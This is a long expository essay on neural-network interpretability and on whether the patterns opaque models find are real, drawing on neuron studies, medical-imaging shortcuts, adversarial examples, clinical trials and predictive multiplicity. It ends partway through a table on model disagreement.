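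The same group had described a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network stored the information there for later layers to recover, as superposition predicts. Cammarata now reports that no later layer uses that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the predicted structure. If he is right, the field's best examples of superposition in image networks were mistakes, though this would not rule out superposition elsewhere.

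Cammarata also tested the idea by training new networks. InceptionV1, the early image-recognition network in which his group found these examples, had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. He retrained it with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. He judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new last layer to be easily interpretable.

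He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. If superposition caused the confusion, smaller networks should have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to remove opacity, because the changes that made the network readable were meant to improve learning. The sparse transformers lost some ability in becoming readable, but there is no obvious trade-off here. However, the result depends on Cammarata's judgment of what is easy to interpret. It also shows that engineers can build a more readable image network, but doing so does not make an existing one easier to read.

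His evidence on language models is more preliminary. He and his colleagues examined Alibaba's openly available model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can have positive or negative values, so they studied the positive and negative directions, or poles, separately. They estimate that about 90 per cent of these poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent have no explanation yet. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model. The models, the tools and the standard of success all changed between the two studies, so the difference does not measure progress in any one of them.

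Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which meanings are treated as related. Cammarata treats the meanings as related in a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He also thinks that neurons often develop by adding neighbouring meanings, a process he calls "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Someone who had not seen this development might miss the connection and call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with how such cases are classified and warns against treating them as precise.

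### Tests in the companion paper

Five Goodfire researchers, including Cammarata, published more careful tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at any one moment. For each token (a word or part of a word), they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Researchers can therefore ignore most weak activations without changing the model's average behaviour very much, although a small rise in average loss could hide a large effect on rare texts.

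Next, Tigges and colleagues studied what each neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". This is better than collecting texts that activate a neuron, because it is based on how the network uses the neuron. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their influence, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

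AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, because a description such as "mentions Colorado" would do well even if the neuron responded to only some mentions of Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that the second model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the researchers considered repairable.

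Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by studying what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but it adds the same thing to the output each time. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

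### Objections to "already clean"

Several researchers thought Cammarata's October essay promised too much, and *Media Monitor* reports the objections of three. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's workings, and thought the essay misled the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thought the claim used the word "readable" too loosely.

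The companion paper, which came after these reactions, answers part of Potts's objection by replacing a hunch with measurements, at least for one model, but it does less to answer Hilton. The figures of 90 per cent for neurons with one main function and below 0.01 per cent for understanding could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata has said that some people took his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

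*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a later reply on the forum LessWrong, quantified the problem of combinations by repeating the first Goodfire test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models.

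The post also questions the figure of 7.8 per cent, because Tigges and colleagues did not count one expert that is always active. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule, though a different ranking of the neurons would need only 12 per cent. The main finding of sparsity still holds, but a larger model can keep a smaller percentage of its neurons and still leave more of them for someone to read.

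### From named neurons to an explained decision

Suppose a large language model assesses loan applications, as in the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, and researchers have correctly named every neuron in it. While the model reads one application, neurons for debt, late payments and religious communities become active. From the names, the researchers can tell what the model has detected, but not why it refused the loan. The religion neuron would be active for every applicant who mentioned a religious community, even when the mention made no difference to the decision.

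To find out what mattered, the researchers have to intervene, for example by switching off the religion neuron and running the file again. This can still mislead them. Suppose the model refuses a loan if either of two neurons is active, and both are. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, because the other still triggers the refusal. Someone who tested one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing every pair would reveal the mistake, but 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs, and three or more neurons might act together.

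The number of neurons is a problem even without such interactions. If each of 286,000 neurons could be described in ten words, explaining how the model processes a single token would take about 2.9 million words. A useful explanation has to leave out almost all of this, and researchers then need to show that they left out the right things.

Explaining why a model wrote "refused" instead of "approved" is much easier than reproducing everything it does with a token, and may require far fewer neurons. According to the reply by inneratom-ai, researchers at the laboratory Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful to the model. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually meant altering many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Named neurons can also be useful before anyone has a full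 explanation, for instance as clues in a safety audit.

The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) judges the Goodfire work by the field's original aims, which included foreseeing harmful behaviour in untested situations. The descriptions did well on ordinary text, but a neuron might have a different effect in situations that such text does not contain. Researchers met this standard with the bracket circuit. They knew what each part did and how the parts were connected, so they could predict a failure before seeing it. That took about a day on a small model and a task they had chosen because it looked simple. Tigges and colleagues have made naming neurons much faster by handing it to AI agents, but they score neurons one at a time. To explain a refused loan, researchers would also have to trace how the neurons worked together in that case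 and correctly predict which changes to the file would have reversed the decision.

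## Whether the patterns that opaque models find are real

Researchers can ask whether the pattern a network relied on exists outside the network, even if they cannot trace how it reached its answer. Weinberger infers from the model's success that the pattern must be real. Andrews warns that scientists who ignore the assumptions built into their methods can mistake statistical artefacts for structure in the world. Deciding who is right in a given case requires a way to tell real patterns from apparent ones.

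### Dennett's test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test as part of an argument about whether beliefs are real. He used a program to print six pictures of 900 dots each. The program printed ten black dots, then ten white dots and so on, which produced a row of black bars, but random noise spoiled some of the dots. Anyone can send such a picture to someone else by listing every dot, at one bit per dot. If only a few dots are wrong, it is shorter to describe the bars and then give the exceptions. According to information theory, an efficient code needs about

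900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits

where p is the share of dots that are wrong, plus a few bits to describe the bars. This comes to about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong and 730 bits if 25 per cent are. If half are wrong, the formula gives 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing of it, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that people miss, and those patterns would have been there all along. He is wary of patterns that nothing could detect, because he thinks a pattern must at least be a candidate for recognition. A pattern that a network detects but people do not would still meet that condition.

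The philosopher McAllister attributes two criteria for a real pattern to Dennett: economy of description and projectability, which means that the pattern carries over to new cases. For a learned model, the two are closely connected. If the loan network's loss uses base-2 logarithms, it equals the number of bits needed to report a borrower's outcome to someone who has a copy of the network. An outcome that the network gave a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits to report, while a coin toss takes 1 bit.

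But the copy also adds to the length of the description. At 16 bits each, the network's 79,051 weights take up about 1.3 million bits, whereas a list showing which of 150,000 borrowers defaulted takes at most 150,000. A network this size therefore shortens the description only if it keeps predicting well for a very large number of borrowers, which a network that had only memorised its training data could not do.

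More than one pattern in the same data can be real. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do much more calculation for each bet. Both can get rich from their bets. Similarly, a scorecard and a neural network may both have found real patterns in the same borrowers.

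However, a pattern can pass Dennett's test merely because of how people collected the data. If the word "portable" on a chest X-ray helps predict disease in a hospital's files, it is part of a real pattern in those files. Before relying on a pattern, people also need to know where else it holds and what produces it.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

Eye specialists cannot normally tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, but a network that Poplin and others trained on nearly 1.8 million photographs can, with an AUC of 0.97. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues got a similar result in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), using software that lets doctors build a network without writing code. They trained it on 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It correctly identified the person's sex in 86.5 per cent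 of 1,287 photographs from a later period of the study, with an AUC of 0.93.

A test within one study cannot rule out that the network relies on quirks of that study's cameras or volunteers. Korot and colleagues therefore tried the network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, which used a different camera, and its accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent. Many of the Moorfields patients had disease in the fovea, the centre of the retina. The network was right about 85.4 per cent of the patients without such disease and 69.4 per cent of those with it, so most of the fall probably came from the disease and not from the network having learned patterns specific to UK Biobank. Similarly, *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 for a varied group of patients.

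These tests show that the pattern holds for different groups of people, but not what it consists of. To find out, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes and used standard tools to picture what it responded to. They used these pictures as a source of hypotheses rather than as explanations, and came up with 14, such as that men have more prominent blood vessels. They then measured photographs that the network had never seen. Nine of the 14 differences showed up in a set of 100, and five of those nine showed up again in another 400. In men, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more junctions and more branches, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker in men.

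Before learning about these differences, 26 ophthalmologists picked the man's eye out of a pair 51.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, they did significantly better.

This is strong evidence that the network led researchers to real differences in anatomy, but weaker evidence about how the best networks work. Delavari and colleagues trained theirs on far fewer photographs, and it reached AUCs of only 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets, so the five differences may leave out much of what Poplin's network uses. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier method with the same limitation. It used features that doctors can name, such as the shape of the optic disc and the path of an artery, and scored about 0.78 for young adults.

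### Race in medical scans

Radiologists generally believed they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category, not a biological one. The networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including some from hospitals that had supplied no training data, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

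The researchers looked for a simple cause and did not find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, such as bone, made little difference. Networks still did well on images so degraded that people could no longer make out any anatomy. In most cases, predictions from one ninth of the image were almost as good as predictions from the whole image.

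Gichoya and colleagues took the results from other hospitals as a sign that the networks did not rely on local habits in how staff take X-rays. Later work has cast doubt on this. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite findings that a model can predict race from the mix of grey levels, without any information about shapes, and that technical settings, such as the direction from which staff take the X-ray, contribute a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026), which compares X-rays of White and Asian patients, concludes that factors other than biology largely drive these predictions.

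The pattern therefore holds at new hospitals, as the retinal pattern does, but it may depend much less on the patients' bodies. Suppose that, at most hospitals, patients from one group more often have their X-rays taken in bed. A network could then use the signs of a bedside X-ray to predict race at those hospitals. Success at a new hospital shows that a pattern is widespread, but the cause could be a common medical practice.

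### Hospital marks and other shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the available data but has little to do with what the model was meant to learn. During the pandemic, researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 from medical images, often taken from several hospitals. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, reports that some models learned to recognize which hospital an image came from instead of signs of the disease. Zech and others had found the same problem in models for detecting pneumonia.

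Suppose one hospital supplies 900 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 100 of patients without it, and another supplies 100 with and 900 without. A network that recognises only the hospital, perhaps from a mark in the corner, can classify 90 per cent of the images correctly. It will do equally well on held-out images from the same two hospitals, but at a third hospital it has no basis for a diagnosis. The pattern it found in the 2,000 images is real by Dennett's test, but it comes from how researchers assembled the collection.

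Testing at a new hospital exposes this kind of shortcut, but not every kind. The asthma rule from the pneumonia project might well have passed this test, since other hospitals probably gave asthmatic patients the same intensive care. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital does not prove that a model used a shortcut either, as the retinal photographs from Moorfields show.

A diagnostic network might also use race as a shortcut, detecting a patient's race and adjusting its diagnosis because some diagnoses are more common in one group in the training data. But a network that can detect race does not necessarily use it. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and others, who found that networks trained to diagnose one disease held about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs. However, Everyday AI reports a 2024 finding by MIT researchers that the models best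 at predicting race, sex and age also showed the largest "fairness gaps" between groups in their diagnoses. This suggests that some models do use such shortcuts, although the correlation does not prove it.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove the information about race by changing the images. They trained diagnostic networks on chest X-rays from one collection and tested them on 51,627 X-rays from another. They then measured how well a simple classifier could predict race from what each network had computed. (The figures are much lower than those of Gichoya and colleagues, whose networks had learned to predict race directly.)

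| Images used | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Everything outside the lungs blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropped to a rectangle around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |

Cropping removed some of the information about race and barely worsened the diagnoses. Blacking out the surroundings removed more, but made the diagnoses noticeably worse. On new images from the original collection, neither method much changed how well the classifier could predict race. Engineers can therefore weaken some shortcuts without fully understanding the network, but they need to know roughly where the unwanted information is.

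### Features that mean nothing to people

Sometimes nobody can say what a pattern consists of, even after looking for it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses a well-known photograph of a panda that researchers altered so slightly that people could not see the change. A network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. The usual view was that such pictures, called adversarial examples, exposed a fault in the networks, which had fitted noise in their training data.

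Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks were responding to something real. By a feature they mean any number that someone can calculate from a picture. Suppose y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature f is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

over ordinary pictures x, so that it tends to be higher for dogs than for cats. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust.

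To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues started with standard training pictures, including CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They gave each picture a random new label, then altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In a harder version, they gave all pictures of one kind the same new label, so the visible features consistently matched the wrong label.

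| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, % of test pictures right | Part of ImageNet, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with the same new label for each kind | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. In the version with random labels, the alterations were almost the only useful link between pictures and labels, so they must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. In the harder version, a network that relied on what people can see would have done worse than guessing.

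Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, people cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to humans and faithful to the model. This supports Weinberger's view that some useful patterns make no sense to people. It also means that making an image network readable may require stopping it from using some patterns that work. Buckner reports that several groups published comments on the experiment, and that even the sceptics replicated and extended its findings.

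*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later questioned what these findings mean. The researchers checked whether the features remain useful when networks learn in other ways. They trained networks with labels, as usual, and with three methods that learn from pictures alone, for example by filling in missing patches. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy achieved with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features but only 0.307 for non-robust ones. On a larger collection, Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one method of training.

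This is good evidence that non-robust features are useful for fewer purposes than robust ones, but it does not show that they are absent from ordinary photographs. A method that never sees the labels is unlikely to pick up a faint feature whose main distinction is that it predicts them. Li and colleagues have adopted a stricter standard, under which a feature counts as truly useful only if it helps with several kinds of learning.

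Other work suggests that adversarial examples have several causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are entangled with meaningful ones from those that are artefacts of a particular data set. The entangled features may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples use no predictive feature and only exploit a weakness in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases. An adversarial example is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a hidden pattern.

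### Artefacts or knowledge

Buckner relates these findings to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Each has also been "grue", Goodman's word for something that is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Yet only "green" seems safe to use in predicting the colour of emeralds after that date. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives people some reason to trust the similarities they notice, but no reason to think those are the only useful ones, so networks might detect others.

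A feature that predicts well could still be an artefact, something the method of observation helps produce. A lens flare in a photograph reveals where the light came from, but the lens shapes it as much as the light does. Buckner gives another example. On a cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably brought on the visual disturbance of a migraine. The disturbance was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not part of the forest.

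But people cannot dismiss a feature just because they cannot see it. Many birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people. Buckner leaves open whether non-robust features are more like the lens flares or the plumage. He adds that the answer may depend on a person's purpose, since a film director may want lens flares in a scene.

He suggests three ways to make progress. Researchers could classify the features and find out which design choices produce each kind. They could look for the same feature with many different methods, because an artefact of one method is less likely to appear with the others. They could also test what happens when they change a feature. If changing a feature of a protein made it fold into a chosen shape, that would be strong evidence that the feature was not an artefact.

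Li and colleagues in effect carried out the second proposal, comparing methods, and the non-robust features did badly. The differences between men's and women's retinas did better, because researchers could measure the blood vessels without the network that had suggested them. Acting on a feature is the most relevant test for medicine. The asthma pattern would fail this test, because giving someone asthma would not protect them from pneumonia. Buckner thinks requiring the test everywhere would be too strict, and some sciences may have to settle for patterns that hold in many different situations.

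### Trials of what happens in use

Doctors often have to decide whether to use a model before anyone knows what its patterns are. London proposed testing such models in trials, as researchers test drugs. In Sweden, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared mammogram reading by radiologists using AI with reading by two radiologists without it. According to the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026), screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44 per cent reduction in radiologists' reading work, according to a report on the trial by ecancer (January 2026).

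Because the way radiologists read each woman's images was assigned at random, differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result. The trial also measured what happened when radiologists used the software, which no test on old images could do. A trial of the pneumonia models would probably have exposed the asthma rule, although some patients might have died before it did.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. Finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A clear fall in cancers between screenings would have been better evidence that the software was catching dangerous tumours early.

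The trial is good evidence for using this software alongside radiologists in a similar screening programme. It is weaker evidence for using a new version, or for using the software in hospitals with different equipment and patients. If the software depends on something peculiar to Swedish mammograms, the trial would not have revealed it.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

People can sometimes check a mathematical answer without trusting whatever produced it. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released that month. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

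OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The proof is therefore correct however the model found it, and nobody has to understand the model's internal workings to check it.

A proof checker can confirm a proof, but a person still has to read the statement to see which result it proves. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a different result, for fluids with no outside force (discussed by Terence Tao in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, November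 2026).

Few of the predictions discussed so far allow this kind of check. A biopsy can confirm a cancer that the software has flagged, but doctors do not normally perform biopsies on women whose mammograms look clear. A bank can see whether a borrower repays, but if it refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. People then have to judge the method by its overall record, because they cannot check each answer.

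### Teaching people the pattern

If people can learn a pattern from a model, they can apply it without the model. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people patterns from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from the program that seemed to go beyond what people knew about chess. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

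The grandmasters learned from puzzles, without any explanation in words. Their comments suggested that they explicitly understood some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but it is hard to tell how complete that understanding was, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). The experiment included only four players, all of them exceptional, so it is also weak evidence of how many other people could learn such concepts.

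Delavari and colleagues, by contrast, first turned their network's clues into differences that people could name and measure, and then taught those to ophthalmologists. This first step allowed them to discard nine of their 14 hypotheses before the lesson. People's ability to learn a pattern does not by itself show that it is real, since they can also learn a shortcut. But an ophthalmologist can check what she has learned against the patient's recorded sex, and a chess player can see whether the new idea wins games.

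### Physics that no physicist understands

Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article by Grace Huckins in MIT Technology Review. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because he thinks the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

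His worry would remain even if every such solution were correct. Experiments could confirm the solutions and a proof checker could verify the mathematics, and an engineer might need nothing more to build a better instrument. Buckner asks the related question of whether science has made progress if its achievements do not increase anyone's understanding. Evidence that a pattern is real does not settle this question, because the answer depends on what people want from science.

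Krenn thinks that new tools, perhaps based on AI themselves, could break such solutions down into parts that people can manage. Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the chess experiment, has redirected her work towards teaching people at least some of what networks have learned. She draws on an idea from education, the "zone of proximal development", which covers what learners can do with help but not yet alone. She told the magazine that she wants her young children to be able to become experts in something, and to keep their agency and the satisfaction of deep understanding.

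Her approach may not work in physics. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with methods they could not fully explain to one another. A grandmaster can win with a move she only partly understands, but physicists need to know why a result holds in order to find its limits or build a theory on it.

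## How chance affects predictions, and who answers for them

Even a model based on a real pattern will be wrong about some people. A bank whose model is right about 80 per cent of applicants knows that the model will misjudge about one in five, but not which ones. When one of them complains, the bank may reply, as people do about accidents, that nobody could have foreseen the mistake.

Weinberger describes accidents as events that are "fully determinate" but have causes too tangled for anyone to trace, such as which strangers share a crosswalk on a given morning. He writes that people usually call something an accident to stop asking why it happened and "to give up on assigning responsibility". He also thinks machine learning handles such events surprisingly well. Someone could use these remarks to argue that if models deal with accidents, their mistakes are accidents too, and nobody has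 to answer for them.

Weinberger doesn't draw this conclusion, and he wants people to find and repair biases in models. In a footnote he gives car crashes as an exception, because Americans call them accidents but "the question of responsibility is not so easily avoided".

Car crashes are the better comparison for a model's errors. A driver cannot foresee when a child will run into the road, but she knows that children sometimes do, and she chose her speed. Whether a bank is in a similar position depends on where the chance came from. It can come from the person's life, from the training run, or from the choice among equally good models, and the bank has very different amounts of control over each.

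### Chance in people's lives

In 2017, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict what would happen to several thousand American families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. The teams used data from a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000. The study's researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and had tested the children at home.

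The teams received 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, all from the years between the child's birth and the age of nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had been through an eviction. They then predicted these outcomes for families whose results the organisers had held back. The score was:

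R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions ÷ sum of squared errors from predicting the training average for everyone)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With a score of 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only about 11 per cent smaller than if the team had predicted the average for everyone, and with a score of 0.05 it is 2.5 per cent smaller.

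The organisers also tried a simple regression on four facts that an expert had picked. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, education and marital status. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others, which supports Rudin's view that complicated models gain little on noisy tabular data.

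The teams used many methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. The size of an error depended heavily on the family and very little on the method, so combining the teams' predictions barely improved them. Newer methods, such as the foundation models that now lead benchmarks for tabular data, might do somewhat better. But since 160 teams predicted the same children's outcomes badly, the data probably lack the information needed to predict them. Salganik and colleagues warn that the result covers six outcomes in one study and that other data might allow better predictions.

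To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. Their analysis divides the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

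Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical. Learning error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with the same record. A better method can reduce only the learning error.

Some of the irreducible error came from events after the data ended. Bella (all the names are pseudonyms) had a happy early childhood and two parents with steady jobs. Then her father died, and she began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. The model predicted an average grade of 3.15 for Charles, on a scale from 1 to 4, but he got 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the term when his grades were measured, he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother found out and stopped it, and his grades recovered.

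In other cases, the study had asked the wrong question or offered too few answers. At age nine, Hennessey told the interviewers that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant of the four options. Children with a cool relationship could have given the same answer, but Hennessey and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes called the police. The model predicted 2.71, and she got 1.25.

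More data would not necessarily help. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 facts and the model used them only singly and in pairs, it would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 families. Adding facts reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, while adding families reduces only learning error.

The word "irreducible" can mislead. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that whether an outcome is predictable depends on the information someone has. Lundberg and colleagues can accept this, because they say that irreducible error would change with a different choice of facts or outcome. The point matters for responsibility because people choose which information to use and how far ahead to predict. No survey at age nine could have recorded Charles's later move to the basement, but a teacher could have asked about it in the term it happened.

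Nobody should blame the teams for failing to foresee the death of Bella's father, so Weinberger's account of accidents fits that error. But his account would not excuse a school that used a prediction made when Bella was nine to decide what she could study at 15, because the school could have known how often such predictions fail.

### Chance in the training run

Training also involves chance because a network starts with random weights. Stein and Raidl report that engineers often have to guess how best to draw these weights.

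Engineers can usually replay this kind of chance, unlike a death in the family. Software produces the "random" weights from a number called a seed. Engineers who keep the seed, the data and the settings can repeat the run, or change the seed to see what else might have happened.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) took networks already trained on everyday photographs, gave the last layer new random weights, and trained each whole network to make a diagnosis from medical images. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of network design and image type, changing only those random weights. Accuracy within a combination differed by up to 16 per cent, but nearly all of these differences could have been due to the limited number of test images. In the main experiments, a statistical test could distinguish only two of the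 1,000 models from the best model in the same combination.

The models still disagreed about individual patients. For one design that classified blood cells, at least two of the 50 models disagreed on 1.2 per cent of the images. For another that assessed breast ultrasounds, at least two disagreed on 50 per cent. A patient having a breast ultrasound could therefore get a different diagnosis because of a random number.

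More accurate models tend to disagree less. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two separately trained networks disagree about as often as each of them is wrong, provided that their predicted probabilities are reliable on average. When a larger network raised accuracy on breast ultrasounds from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent, the share of patients on whom all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and the overall amount of disagreement hardly changed, but about 5 per cent of the images moved between the stable and unstable groups. An upgrade can therefore change which patients' predictions depend on chance, even when the overall amount of disagreement stays about the same.

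The models can agree and still be wrong. All 50 made the same mistakes on some images, and retraining them with new seeds, however many times, would not have revealed those errors.

### Choosing among equally good models

Differences between training runs are one source of predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give the same person different outcomes. Engineers also get different models when they change how they clean the data or which facts they include. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two ways to measure this multiplicity. Both compare a baseline model, usually the one the bank plans to use, with its Rashomon set, which contains every model of the same kind whose error rate exceeds the baseline's by at most ε.

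- *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one competitor gives a different prediction from the baseline.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the bank replaced the baseline with a single competitor.

Suppose a bank has ten applicants and three models that predict whether each will repay. Each model is right about eight of them.

| Model | Wrong about applicants | Disagrees with A about applicants |
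|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | none |
| B | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| C | 4 and 5 | 1, 2, 4 and 5 |

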